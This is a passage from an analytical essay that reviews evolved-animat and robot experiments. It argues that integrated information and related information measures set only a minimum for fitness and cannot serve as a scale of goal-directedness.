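Plotting Φ_MC against fitness for all of the roughly 7,500 sampled ancestors helps explain the spread. The points have a sharp lower edge that rises with fitness, and many lie just above it. There is no upper edge below the 12-bit maximum. Sensorimotor and predictive information show the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a certain fitness requires a minimum complexity, and that animats can add more without any change in fitness. They treat ancestors from the same run as if they were a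 sample from many runs, an assumption that Edlund and colleagues avoided. The plot therefore provides fewer independent tests of the edge than it has points.

They also plotted a hand-designed animat, which they call *Einstein*. Its fitness is close to the highest that these slightly random gates allow. It has a sensorimotor information of 1.08 bits out of a possible 2, a predictive information of 2.98 bits and a Φ_MC of 1.68 bits. These values are just above the minimum for its fitness, because a designer who knows what the maze requires can leave out everything else.

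Joshi and colleagues attribute the surplus in evolved animats to degeneracy, meaning that many different structures can reach the same fitness. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, where identical parts do the same job, as the duplicate gates do in the fittest animat of the earlier study. A good example of degeneracy in that study is a run that reached 74% of maximal fitness, in which the memory node and the motors form a feedback loop. By default, the node encodes the expectation that the next beacon will not point right. A beacon that does point right changes the node's value, which returns to the default once the animat has started moving right. This circuit does almost the same job as the fittest animat's but is wired quite differently.

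The definition of Φ_MC helps to explain why the scatter goes upward only. If an animat has three hidden nodes that don't affect its behaviour, a mutation can rewire them without reducing its fitness. If the rewired nodes form a tightly connected loop, that loop may have a higher Φ than the circuit that steers the animat and so become the main complex, which raises Φ_MC. Because Φ_MC is the highest value over all subsets of nodes, idle nodes can raise it but never lower it. Predictive information over the whole controller behaves similarly, because extra nodes can increase the information that the present state carries about the next but can't reduce it. This may be why predictive information had the weakest correlation with fitness in the original study.

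### Representation in the block game

The maze results come from one task and one kind of controller. Marstaller and colleagues measured representation (R) in the block game. They evolved 200 populations of Markov brains and 200 of artificial neural networks for 10,000 generations. Both had 16 nodes and wiring that mutations could change. Unlike in the Markov brains, each node's value in the neural networks was a weighted sum of its inputs, squashed into the range from −1 to 1. Every animat faced all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction of movement.

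Average R and fitness rose over the generations in both kinds of controller, and both ended higher in the Markov brains. Perfect play evolved in 18 of the 200 Markov brain runs, while the best neural network handled 77 of the 80 blocks correctly. Across the finished runs, R correlated with fitness at 0.55 in the Markov brains. In the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

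In the neural networks, R rose with fitness over time, but the networks with more R at the end were not the better players. Similarly, height and vocabulary both increase as children grow up, but tall ten-year-olds don't know more words than short ones. A joint rise along the line of descent is therefore weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because any two quantities that start low in random controllers and tend to grow will appear to be linked. In an earlier trial with neural networks of fixed wiring, Marstaller and colleagues found that fitness increased while R stayed roughly constant.

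They suspect that the neural networks store information poorly because each node can compute only one kind of function. The way they calculated R may also be partly responsible. To get discrete states, they converted every hidden value below zero to 0 and every other value to 1, which can discard information the network uses but can't add any. They argue that this conversion introduces no bias, but the identity they rely on is exact only for very fine divisions, and a division into two is the coarsest possible. Either way, the same measure in the same task gave a clear correlation for one architecture and none for another.

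In the Markov brains, sensorimotor information rose at first and then fell while fitness continued to improve. The variety of the animats' movements stayed about the same, so a growing share of it must have depended on something other than the current sensor readings. That fits a task that requires memory, as does the finding that R was higher for the state of the world two steps earlier than for its present state. If sensorimotor information graded goal-directedness, these animats would have become less goal-directed for most of their evolution as they got better at catching the right blocks. In the maze, the same measure correlated positively with fitness, although that task also rewards memory.

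### Controllers without selection

To check that selection produces high Φ_MC, Joshi and colleagues ran the maze experiment with parents chosen at random. The animats never became good at the maze. In another control, they let 64 populations evolve normally for 45,000 generations, by which time the best animat had reached 91.27% of maximal fitness and the highest Φ_MC was 1.57 bits. They then chose parents at random for another 1,000 generations, after which the highest fitness was 0.03%, with a Φ_MC of 0.12 bits.

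These controls rule out that Φ_MC rises in Markov brains just because mutations accumulate. They don't help to decide what the measure grades, because switching selection off destroys both the animat's ability to reach the exit and the processing behind it. They also don't show whether the collapse is specific to Markov brains, in which random mutations easily break a working circuit.

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, found a different pattern in another simulated world, Polyworld. Yaeger and colleagues first presented the experiment in 2008, before the maze studies. Polyworld has no scoring rule. Agents with neural networks and simple vision look for food, fight and mate, and those that do this well leave more offspring. The starting population can't sustain itself and has to adapt or die out.

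The researchers wanted to know whether selection drives complexity up or complexity just drifts up from a simple start. They first ran a simulation normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. Then they ran it again from the same starting conditions, with births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which agents became parents and which died. The two runs therefore had the same population sizes and comparable amounts of mutation, but an agent's behaviour affected its chances of surviving and reproducing only in the normal run. They ran ten such pairs, with each run lasting about 400 generations.

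Their measure, which they call neural complexity, is

$$C(X)=H(X)-\sum_i H(x_i\mid X-x_i)$$

where $X$ is the state of all the neurons that process information and $X-x_i$ is the state of all of them except neuron $i$. The sum removes the variation that each neuron has independently of the others, so $C$ is zero when all the neurons vary independently. It isn't the same as Φ, because it involves no search for a weakest cut, but it is also supposed to capture a combination of integration and specialisation.

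For about the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster under selection. Then it levelled off in the selected populations but continued to rise in the drifting ones, which overtook them at around step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, the drifting populations were significantly more complex, with a mean of about 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues explain that once a population has found a solution that is good enough, most changes make things worse, so selection holds complexity steady. Complexity in the drifting populations stopped rising when their genomes became an even mix of ones and zeros. In three of the ten selected runs, complexity jumped again late on, apparently as a new or improved behaviour spread, and reached about the level of the drifting runs.

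Agents in the drifting populations score higher on $C$ than agents whose ancestors had to find food and mates, even though the drifting agents' ancestors reproduced regardless of what they did. This is a problem for using $C$ as a scale of goal-directedness. Φ_MC falls to almost nothing in drifting Markov brains, but the main reason may be that random Markov brains have little integration to begin with. Random networks of another kind can have plenty of it, so Φ would not necessarily have put the two populations in the right order.

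A recent result with trained agents supports this suspicion. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) compares trained and untrained versions of an agent with a recurrent network. It uses a relative of Φ based on a method that divides information into what components carry separately, redundantly or only together. Under the same replayed conditions, the untrained agents averaged 2.98 on this measure and the trained ones 1.42. The paper concludes that the integration comes from the recurrent architecture, and that learning reduces the total and changes its composition.

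Other recent work is more favourable to the measures. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies information decomposition to reinforcement learning agents, which adjust their behaviour to get more reward. It tracks causal emergence, which is roughly the information about a system's future that only the system as a whole provides. Causal emergence changed in line with reward in most tasks, and in all of them it predicted how well the agent would eventually do. But a measure can predict an agent's progress on a task without being higher in more goal-directed agents, just as growth rate in childhood can predict adult height without being highest in the tallest adults.

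*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) proposes that as a network gets better at predicting its inputs, Φ rises, peaks, and then declines as responses become more stereotyped. The proposal is meant to reconcile conflicting findings and has not yet been tested over a full course of learning. If it is right, a network with a moderate Φ could have barely started to learn or almost finished.

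### Why a floor gives no scale

Edlund and colleagues hoped that measures of integration would eventually predict fitness in cases where nobody can measure it directly. The floor in the maze data shows how much of that is possible. Let $m(F)$ be the smallest Φ_MC that an animat with fitness $F$ can have. Then

$$\Phi_{MC}\ge m(F)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F\le m^{-1}(\Phi_{MC})$$

since $m$ rises with fitness. A measured Φ_MC thus puts an upper limit on how well the animat can do in that maze and no lower limit. If the value is very low, the animat can't be a good maze runner. If it is high, the animat may be excellent or hopeless.

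Suppose, for example, that 60% fitness requires at least 0.4 bits and 90% requires at least 1.4. One animat scores 90% with 1.4 bits. Another scores 60% but has 1.8 bits, because some of its idle nodes form a loop. Both meet the minimum for their fitness, but ranking them by Φ_MC puts the less fit animat first. A low Φ_MC can therefore rule out high fitness, but a higher Φ_MC doesn't show that one animat is fitter than another.

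The correlation coefficient therefore depends heavily on how much surplus the animats have. Joshi and colleagues explain the earlier 0.94 this way, noting that correlations are high when most animats are close to the floor and weaken as more of them move away from it. If the experimenters had imposed a small fitness penalty for every gate, selection would probably have removed much of the surplus and raised the correlation, even if every animat steered through the maze exactly as before. So a coefficient of 0.94 or 0.79 partly reflects the conditions under which the animats evolved, including how long they had been evolving and how many spare nodes they had.

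Grading each animat by the minimum its fitness requires would remove the surplus, but the grade would then just be fitness in different units, as with relevant information.

Within one task and one type of controller, a strong correlation with fitness makes a measure worth considering as a proxy for functional complexity. Good play also requires a minimum value of the measure, so a lower value can rule out competence. Neither the correlation nor the minimum supports comparisons between tasks. Albantakis and colleagues found that the growth of integration in block catchers depends on how much sequential memory their environment requires, so a value too low for good play in one game may be enough in another.

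## Experiments that change the task, the sensors or the body

Albantakis and colleagues varied the task and kept the animat the same to find out how memory demand affects integration. The animat is three units wide, with two upward-looking sensors separated by a one-unit gap, two motors and at most four hidden nodes. Blocks start 36 rows up and drift one unit sideways per step, in a world 16 columns wide whose left and right edges join. Each animat faces 128 blocks. The gates are deterministic, and the first ancestors have none, so their Φ^Max is zero, the lowest possible value. For each of four tasks, the researchers ran evolution 50 times for 60,000 generations and followed one line of descent per run.

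The tasks differ only in block sizes and in which blocks the animat should catch. In Task 1, only the larger block can cover both sensors at once, so a single reading can identify it. The animat still needs memory to tell which way a block is moving. In Task 2, neither block can cover both sensors, so judging size takes memory too. Task 3 has four sizes, but one remembered reading is enough to sort them. In Task 4, every block can cover both sensors, and the animat has to combine memory of at least three time steps.

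| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Mean final fitness | Mean correlation of Φ^Max with fitness | Best fitness with one hidden node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.11 | 92.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.21 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.27 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.50 | 77.3% |

Each correlation is an average of 50 coefficients, one per line of descent, so the comparable maze figure is the 0.69 that Joshi and colleagues found within their runs. In Task 1, an ancestor's fitness is almost uncorrelated with its Φ^Max, but the correlation strengthens as the tasks demand more memory. The number of concepts in the whole brain, which counts feedforward mechanisms as well as integrated ones, correlates more strongly with fitness than Φ^Max does in every task, from 0.38 in Task 1 to 0.71 in Task 4. Getting better at these games usually took more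 mechanisms, but they didn't have to be integrated.

The comparison between tasks is more damaging to the idea of a common scale, because Φ^Max tends to rank the less successful animats higher. Task 4 animats ended up missing about one block in five, and Task 1 animats about one in seventeen, yet Φ^Max was significantly higher in Task 4. The published rank test implies that a randomly chosen Task 4 line has a higher Φ^Max than a randomly chosen Task 1 line about 66% of the time.

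Albantakis and colleagues also compared the tasks at equal fitness. They compared all 50 lines from Task 1 with the seven fittest Task 4 lines, whose average fitness came closest to the Task 1 average. When a Task 4 line is paired with a Task 1 line, the Task 4 line has the higher Φ^Max about 91% of the time. The seven lines also had higher Φ^Max than the lines from Tasks 2 and 3. Seven is a small sample, and it includes only the few runs that found a good solution to a hard game. Still, as the adaptive-complexity reading predicts, the task that requires more memory goes with more integration at the same rate of success.

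Not all the other measures agreed with Φ^Max. Predictive information rose in every task and was highest in Task 4. Sensorimotor information peaked early in Tasks 1 and 2 and then fell, as it had in Marstaller and colleagues' block game.

### The same game with worse sensors or motors

Albantakis and colleagues ran an experiment that rules out one defense of the goal-directedness reading, namely that Task 4's players should score higher because their goal is more demanding. The researchers went back to Task 1, fixed one of the two sensors at 0, and evolved 50 new lines. The blocks and the scoring rule stayed the same, but no single reading could now identify the larger block.

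The lines that evolved with one sensor had an average final fitness of 82.8%, although four reached 98.4%. Their Φ^Max was significantly higher than that of the two-sensor lines. If one line is picked at random from each group, the one-sensor line has the higher Φ^Max about 71% of the time. The gap was wider for the 19 one-sensor lines that matched the two-sensor lines in fitness. Brains that evolved for the easiest game with one sensor had about as many concepts and as much integration as those that evolved for the hardest game with two.

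Disabling a motor had a similar effect. The animat could then move in only one direction, which still let it reach any column because the edges of the world join. It could tell large blocks from small ones as before, but it had to plan its movements over several steps. Fitness averaged 78.8% and never exceeded 87.5%, so there was no one-motor group that matched the two-motor animats in fitness. Φ^Max was still higher with one motor in about 70% of pairings, although the one-motor animats had the same goal as the two-motor animats and reached it less often.

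An illustration from Langer and Ay's work on embodied agents helps us judge the defender's earlier reply that success with poorer equipment takes more goal-directedness. A sailor without instruments has to work out her direction from the sun and stars, whereas a migrating bird can sense the earth's magnetic field directly. If the sailor buys a navigation system, her brain does much less of the work, but we would not normally say that she is now less set on reaching the harbour.

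The third restriction was noise. In 50 further lines, each sensor reading had a 1% chance of being wrong. As a group, these animats developed no more integration than those that evolved without noise, but the 20 lines that coped best with it had more concepts and tended weakly toward larger main complexes. Albantakis and colleagues point out that sensor noise generally lowers measures of the information passing from the world to the animat, however well the brain compensates, while the compensation can raise integration. The same change in the sensors can thus lower one proposed measure of goal-directedness and raise another.

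### One controller in calm and rough conditions

The controllers differ in all these comparisons because each group evolved under its own conditions. But some of the measures can change a great deal even when the controller stays the same.

Suppose a device sits on a track. At each step, with probability $p$, something pushes it one unit to the left or to the right, both equally often. A sensor registers the push, and the motor moves the device one unit back. It cancels every push, so it keeps its position perfectly whatever $p$ is. Because the motor's response follows from the sensor state without exception, and each sensor state has its own response, sensorimotor information equals the entropy of the sensor:

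$$I(S:M)=h(p)+p$$

Here $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether a push comes. A push comes in a fraction $p$ of the steps, and its direction then adds one more bit.

With no pushes, the sensorimotor information is 0 bits. At $p=0.1$ it is $0.469+0.1=0.569$ bits, and at $p=0.5$ it is $1+0.5=1.5$ bits. It peaks at about 1.585 bits when $p$ is two thirds, then falls to 1 bit when a push comes at every step, because only the direction is uncertain. The device has the same mechanism and the same perfect record in every case. If sensorimotor information graded goal-directedness, sheltering the device from all pushes would reduce its goal-directedness to zero.

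A real robot shows the same dependence. In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, Lungarella and Sporns (2006) used a small humanoid whose head camera tracks a red ball attached to its own hand. The arm periodically jumps to a random position, and the head has to find the ball again. They measured transfer entropy from the camera to the head motors, which is the information that the sensor's recent past gives about the motor's next state beyond what the motor's own past gives. With the same tracking program throughout, the peak value was 0.29 bits when the ball jumped every 5 steps, 0.23 bits when it jumped every 20, and 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100. There was no significant transfer when the ball never moved.

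If two robots do different tasks and one scores six times as high as the other, the cause may be a better controller or a ball that jumps more often.

### Feeding in every input equally often

One remedy is for the experimenter to put the sensors into each possible state equally often, instead of using the inputs that the world happens to supply, and record the response. The device on the track has three sensor states (no push, left and right), so this version of sensorimotor information is $\log_2 3\approx 1.585$ bits at every value of $p$ and no longer depends on the weather. If goal-directedness is a disposition, there is also good reason to measure an agent this way, because a thermostat in a room that happens to stay at 20 degrees would still turn on the heating if the room cooled.

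Φ^Max already applies this remedy inside the brain, but the published values are averages over the states that each animat went through while playing. The state matters, since the main complex of the fittest Task 4 animat contained three hidden nodes in some states and only two in others. If a brain's Φ^Max is 1 when it is responding to a push and 0.2 when it is idle, its average is 0.28 when it responds 10% of the time and 0.6 when it responds half the time. The average therefore still depends on the world, which affects how often each state occurs. Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023) extended the 2014 animat study in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*. As the title indicates, Φ varied with surprisal, which is high when an observation is improbable.

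An experimenter could give every state equal weight in this average too. The number would then depend on the wiring alone, but one drawback is that unused wiring would count in full. An experimenter could add a fourth sensor state for upward pushes, which never happen on the device's track, and a fourth response to go with it. With equal weights, the device's sensorimotor information would rise from 1.585 to 2 bits, although its behaviour would never change. A defender may welcome this as extra readiness, but the value would also be 2 bits if the new circuit responded to an upward push by pushing the device further up, so equal weighting does nothing about the relabelling problem.

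Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how the sensor encodes the world. Suppose the device's sensor uses two codes for a left push, one for gusts and one for knocks, and the motor treats both alike. There are then four equally weighted inputs, two of which lead to the same response, and the value drops from 1.585 to 1.5 bits even though the pushes on the track and the device's responses to them are unchanged. Weighting inputs by how often they naturally occur avoids this problem, because splitting a code in two doesn't change the frequency of each response.

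Besides these drawbacks, uniform inputs remove the environment's effect only on the measurement of a finished controller. The environment also affects which controllers evolve. Animats in Task 4 are wired differently from animats in Task 1 because the two tasks selected for different wiring, and changing the test inputs doesn't change that wiring.

### When the body or the surroundings do part of the work

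Many agents get some of the help that the bowl gives the marble. In *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, Polani (2011) calculated how much this help can reduce the information an agent needs. His agent moves north, east, south or west at each step on an 11-by-11 grid surrounded by walls, and its task is to reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible. He computed relevant information, which here is the minimum information that the agent's moves must carry about its position.

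With the goal in the top right corner, perfect play takes only 0.166 bits per step. In 100 of the 121 cells, both north and east lead closer to the goal, so the agent can toss a coin between them without knowing where it is. Only the 10 other cells along the top wall and the 10 along the right wall require a particular move, and each of these moves takes one bit more than the coin toss. The average over the grid is therefore $20/121\approx 0.165$ bits. An agent that always tosses the coin, knowing nothing about its position, reaches the goal in about 14.5 steps on average, compared with 10.1 for perfect play, because the walls stop it from overshooting the corner.

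Moving the goal to the centre shortens the average route to 5.5 steps but raises the information required to about 1.17 bits per step, seven times as much. The walls no longer help the agent, and without information it takes about 205 steps. Both agents perform perfectly with the same body on the same grid, so the difference in bits comes from where the goal lies in relation to the walls.

Polani then put the goal back in the corner and scrambled the controls. In one cell, the command "north" might move the agent north, and in the next it might move the agent west. The scrambling is fixed, so the agent can take it into account, and its best route is as short as before. Although the goal, the world and the behaviour an onlooker would see are unchanged, perfect play now requires more than 1.1 bits per step, because the agent has to know which cell it is in to know what its commands will do.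 Swapping the same two commands everywhere on the grid would not change the requirement.

In robotics, morphological computation refers to cases where the body's interaction with the world reduces what the controller has to compute. Langer and Ay (2021) studied it together with integrated information in *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*. Their simulated agents are small two-wheeled robots on a racetrack that die if they touch a wall. Each has two binary feelers, two controller nodes and two motor nodes. Langer and Ay directly computed policies that maximise the chance of surviving the next two moves, rather than evolving the agents, and used 100 random starting points for each of several feeler lengths.

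Langer and Ay measure integrated information as how much each controller node's next state depends on the other node's present state, given its own state and the sensors. They measure morphological computation as how much the next sensor reading depends on the present one, given the action. As the agents' feelers got longer, morphological computation rose and integrated information fell steadily. They conclude that the more an agent can rely on its body's interaction with the world, the less integration its controller needs.

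Some of their other results complicate this conclusion. Survival was best at medium feeler lengths, from 1.25 to 2.25 units, but integrated information fell steadily as the feelers got longer, so it did not track survival. It was highest with the shortest feelers, where the controller had almost no influence on the motors. When Langer and Ay cut the connection from the controller to the motors, integrated information fell with feeler length as before. The controller was then doing no work that the body could take over, so the fall must have another source, at least in these agents. A likely one is that longer feelers touch the walls more often and so change the controller's inputs, as rougher conditions do for the device on the track.

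So the experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems that a good body reduces the work the brain has to do, though Polani's calculation establishes that it can. It is stronger evidence against using integrated information as a scale, because a controller can score highly on it without affecting anything the agent does. Langer and Ay recommend also measuring the information that flows into and out of the controller. Agents survived better with a controller at roughly the feeler lengths where both of these flows were high.

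The measure of morphological computation needs similar caution, because an outside observer calculates it. *Morphological Computation*, a critical essay on the concept, warns against assuming that the organism has access to all the information the observer has. A regularity in the sensor readings helps an agent only if its controller can use it.

Lungarella and Sporns found that behaviour and body shape also create part of the information. When their humanoid tracked the ball normally, the ball stayed near the centre of the image, and the pixels there shared more information with each other. When they replaced the head's live commands with recorded ones, the head moved in the same patterns but no longer followed the ball. The structure in the image weakened, and almost no information passed from the camera to the motors.

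One experiment varied the layout of a simulated wheeled robot's retina. A retina with receptors packed densely into the centre produced more information flow, both from sensors to motors and back, than one with receptors spread more evenly. The robot's behaviour was qualitatively the same with every layout. Two robots that approach the same red spheres in much the same way can therefore have different information flow because their retinas differ. Bodies can also help in ways that none of these measures capture, such as when an animat uses its own position under a block as a form of memory.

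### Limits of the architecture

The animats of Albantakis and colleagues can have up to four hidden nodes without penalty. Both the lack of a penalty and the limit affect Φ^Max, because the first allows surplus integration and the second favors brains that get more out of each node.

The pressure toward integration comes from how a network stores past sensor readings. One method is a chain, in which two nodes copy the two sensors, two more copy the first pair a step later, and so on. A chain has no feedback, so its Φ^Max is zero. A node that feeds only itself can also store something without adding to Φ^Max. A chain needs two nodes for each remembered reading, so a complete record of three readings takes six, but the animats have only four hidden nodes. Their brains therefore have to compress the record, and loops between nodes are an efficient way to do this. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge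 that a brain with Φ = 0 could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time steps. Animats with a dozen hidden nodes might therefore show a much weaker link between memory demand and integration, even with the same games and goals.

The gates matter in a similar way. A node in these brains can compute any logical function of its inputs, including exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A node that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold needs at least one other node to compute exclusive-or. Two brains that do the same job can therefore differ in their number of nodes and connections, and so in what there is to integrate, because their builders gave them different gates. The wiring rules matter just as directly, because they determine whether sensors and motors can belong to the main complex.

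Animats can also use fewer than the four hidden nodes they are allowed. A brain with one hidden node always has a Φ^Max of zero. Such a brain can reach a fitness of 92.2% in Task 1, close to the average final fitness of all the Task 1 lines, but only 77.3% in Task 4. Selection in Task 4 therefore favours extra hidden nodes, which integration requires. Part of the difference in Φ^Max between the tasks may reflect how many hidden nodes the animats use. Comparing only animats with the same number of working hidden nodes would show how large that part is.

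### With the task, the body and the size held fixed

One comparison in the 2014 experiment avoids most of these problems because it stays within Task 4 and one design of animat. All eight lines that exceeded 90% fitness had an integrated main complex, and the best brain without one reached 89.8%. Albantakis and colleagues add that an unintegrated brain with four hidden nodes might still be able to solve the task, even if evolution didn't find one. Within these limits, integration seems nearly necessary for very good play. This is again a minimum, and it holds only for this game. In Tasks 1 and 2, perfect players evolved both with and without integration.

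A later experiment, in Langer and Ay's *Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity* (2024), holds the same things fixed and finds the opposite ordering. It returns to the racetrack with robots that learn over 20,000 steps, and a robot that touches a wall now gets stuck until it has turned away. Each robot must learn an internal model that predicts its next sensor readings, and uses that model to help choose its movements. The researchers called the best third of the robots successful. These robots stayed unstuck for more than 16.8% of the steps, which is a low threshold but twice what random movement achieves.

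In the successful robots, integrated information rose during the first 400 steps and then dropped to between 0.05 and 0.15 bits. In the unsuccessful ones, it ended between 0.3 and 0.38 bits. These ranges cover all the feeler lengths, so the successful robots ended with lower values whichever body they had. Unsuccessful robots also spend more time stuck against walls, and their unusual inputs may account for some of the gap. But ranking the robots by integrated information at the end of training would put most of the unsuccessful ones at the top.

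Integration is still useful to these robots. Langer and Ay also built a version in which the two controller nodes can't influence each other, so integrated information is always zero. Only 2.1% of those robots succeeded, compared with 33.3% of the intact ones, and on average they did barely better than robots that move at random. The few that succeeded had a more complex prediction process instead. Integration seems to matter while a robot is learning how its environment behaves, and much less after it has learned.

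A further group of robots supports this interpretation. The researchers gave these robots an accurate model built from the robots' own experience, so they did not have to learn one. They were free of the walls about 34% of the time on average, more than twice as often as the robots that had to learn their own model. Cutting the link between their two controller nodes made almost no difference (the averages were 33.7% and 33.8%). All the groups had the same goal, the same bodies and two controller nodes each, so whether they needed integration depended on whether they had to learn the model.

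## Cases where the measures and fitness come apart

In the first two block games of Albantakis and colleagues, 35 lines of descent ended with a perfect score, but only some of them had integrated brains. Perfect scorers are easier to compare than animats with the same imperfect score, which may fail on different blocks, so that a defender of the measures can say they weren't equally good.

### Perfect players with and without integration

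In Task 1, where a single reading can identify the larger block, 13 of the 50 lines ended up handling all 128 blocks correctly. Seven of these had a Φ^Max of zero, and six had integrated brains (a Φ^Max above zero). In Task 2, where judging size takes memory, 22 lines were perfect, and 16 of them had integrated brains. Integrated brains were more common among the perfect lines in Task 2 (73% against 46%), but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

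The seven unintegrated solutions to Task 1 all have the same working circuit, in which two hidden nodes each feed back to themselves but not to each other. In the typical integrated solution, the hidden nodes also feed back to each other. One such integrated brain has a perfect score but an average Φ^Max of only 0.10.

A scale of goal-directedness based on Φ^Max would give the seven unintegrated champions the same score as their first ancestors, which sat still. Albantakis explains that a motionless animat scores 47% because some of the right blocks happen to land on it and some of the wrong ones miss. To score 0%, an animat would have to catch every large block and avoid every small one, which would require telling the sizes apart as well as a perfect player does.

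Two of the Task 1 lines reached 100% fitness, one after losing integration and the other after gaining it. In the first line, fitness and integration rose together around generation 9,216, but at generation 13,824 the brain lost its integration and fitness jumped. In the second, the animats stayed at 87.5% for about 40,000 generations with no main complex and a single concept in the whole brain. A main complex appeared at generation 51,712, and fitness had reached 100% by the next sample, 512 generations later. The second line alone would suggest that the animats needed integration to reach perfect fitness. If Φ^Max graded goal-directedness, though, the first line would have become less goal-directed just as it got better at its only task.

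The first line is less unusual than it may seem, since measures of the main complex rose significantly with fitness in only 12 of the 50 Task 1 lines. In Task 4, which showed the strongest average link between the measures and fitness, they rose significantly in 33 lines.

Even in Task 4, the link between Φ^Max and fitness weakens when we compare only the final animats. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, report a correlation of 0.54 over all the sampled ancestors, many of which are close relatives. Among the 50 final animats, which are independent of each other, the correlation was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. A sample of 50 could miss a moderate correlation, so this result doesn't rule one out. But two simpler quantities did pass the same test. The number of concepts correlated with fitness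 at 0.56, and the entropy of the hidden and motor nodes at 0.63, so the variety of a brain's states predicted its fitness better than Φ^Max did. Albantakis and Tononi's explanation is that extra integration does an unfit animat no harm.

Where the integrated solutions do stand out is in their variety. The seven unintegrated lines in Task 1 ended with only two kinds of behaviour between them, while the six integrated lines all behaved differently. Counting every perfect ancestor gives a similar picture:

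| Perfect animats | Different transition tables | Different behaviours | Different wirings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, integrated | 341 | 332 | 15 |
| Task 1, unintegrated | 60 | 44 | 11 |
| Task 2, integrated | 920 | 407 | 34 |
| Task 2, unintegrated | 235 | 85 | 30 |

These totals partly depend on how long each kind of line stayed perfect. But individual unintegrated lines also varied less than individual integrated ones. Albantakis and colleagues infer that an integrated brain has more possible mutations that leave fitness unchanged. However, once a line had found a perfect solution of one kind, few of its descendants had a perfect solution of the other kind.

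Albantakis and Tononi think this variety could help animats adapt faster when their world changes. That would bring integration closer to goal-directedness, since reaching the same end under new conditions is a large part of what people mean by the term. But they are describing adaptation over generations, through mutation, and a lineage can regain high fitness that way even if each of its members fails as soon as anything changes.

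### "A Tale of Two Animats"

Albantakis's essay compares one perfect player of each kind. She accepts that their success doesn't distinguish them, and asks whether either could have a goal of its own.

She starts with the obvious description, that the animat wants the size-1 blocks to land on it and the size-3 blocks to miss. Such a description fits both animats perfectly, as expected, because the experimenters wrote that rule into the selection procedure. It captures facts about the animat's universe but leaves open whether anything inside the animat corresponds to it.

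Researchers can also look in the brain for information about the blocks, either by measuring representation (R) or by decoding, which means training a classifier to guess the block's size or direction from the state of the nodes. Albantakis objects that both methods measure correlations between brain states and features that an observer has picked out. A classifier may succeed by using information that the brain never uses. The amounts of information are also small. Two hidden nodes and two motors could carry at most 4 bits, and even animats with ten hidden nodes reached an R of only about 0.6 bits in a similar game.

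She therefore replaces correlation with causal constraint. Information matters to a system only if one of its mechanisms can be in several states and other mechanisms respond to which state it is in. For a mechanism in state $m_t$ inside a system with states $z$, she defines its effect information as

$$ei(m_t)=D\big(p(z_{t+1}\mid m_t),\;p(z_{t+1})\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two probability distributions. It measures how far the mechanism's present state narrows down what the system does next. Cause information does the same for the past. An AND gate with two inputs is a simple case. If we know nothing about the gate, each of the four input patterns has a probability of one in four. If the gate is on, both inputs must have been on, so one pattern goes to certainty. If it is off, three patterns remain possible, which is a much weaker constraint. Albantakis argues that a goal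 that means something to the system itself must be found among constraints like these, because a difference that no mechanism registers can't matter to the system.

Then she asks what the system is. Under integrated information theory, a set of nodes forms a single entity only if every part of it and the rest constrain each other. The two hidden nodes in the integrated animat meet this condition, but no set of nodes in the feedforward animat does. She describes the feedforward animat as a cascade of switches around which any boundary would be arbitrary. So nothing in it could have a goal, however well it plays.

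The argument depends mostly on this last step, which requires accepting the theory's account of what counts as one thing. One could draw the boundary differently. The feedforward animat has one body, which moves as a unit, and its movements feed back to its sensors through the world. The calculation of Φ^Max covers only the brain, so it leaves out that loop. Someone who thinks goals belong to whole animals in their surroundings could reasonably say that both animats pass.

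Albantakis claims very little for the integrated animat. Its two hidden nodes allow at most three mechanisms (each node alone and the pair), which at best could register something like "same" or "different". She thinks that intrinsic goals need an enormous number of mechanisms, and that we can't infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed. In the online discussion of the essay, she wrote that neither animat has the goal of perfect fitness, and that she couldn't yet say what kind of causal structure would amount to having a goal. Integration is only a necessary condition on her account. She gives no reason to think that an animat with twice the Φ^Max has twice as much of a goal, or any goal.

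The closest thing to an aim that anyone has found in these causal structures is a concept in the fittest Task 4 animat. When the animat follows a block to the right, two of its three hidden nodes are on, and together they ensure that the hidden nodes will be in the same state at the next step. That state also turns on the right motor, so Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the concept could mean "keep going right", with a matching concept for the left. They stress that this is an interpretation from outside. The concept also concerns a direction of movement, whereas the fitness rule rewards catching and avoiding blocks.

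A reader in the same discussion pointed out that this approach would look unusual to biologists who follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett. These biologists explain goal-directed behaviour by selection and ascribe goals to things because doing so helps predict what they will do, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. By that standard both animats have the same goal, since the prediction "it will catch the small blocks" is right about both every time. Albantakis replied that accounts of meaning in terms of information processing often sound convincing in the abstract but fail when someone has to explain how a particular circuit implements them. Her essay grants that talk of goals is useful to us, since if an antelope is running away, there may well be a lion. But she holds that this usefulness only explains why we see goals in the animats and doesn't mean that they have any.

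I don't think the two sides can settle this with data on animats, because they want the word for different jobs. 

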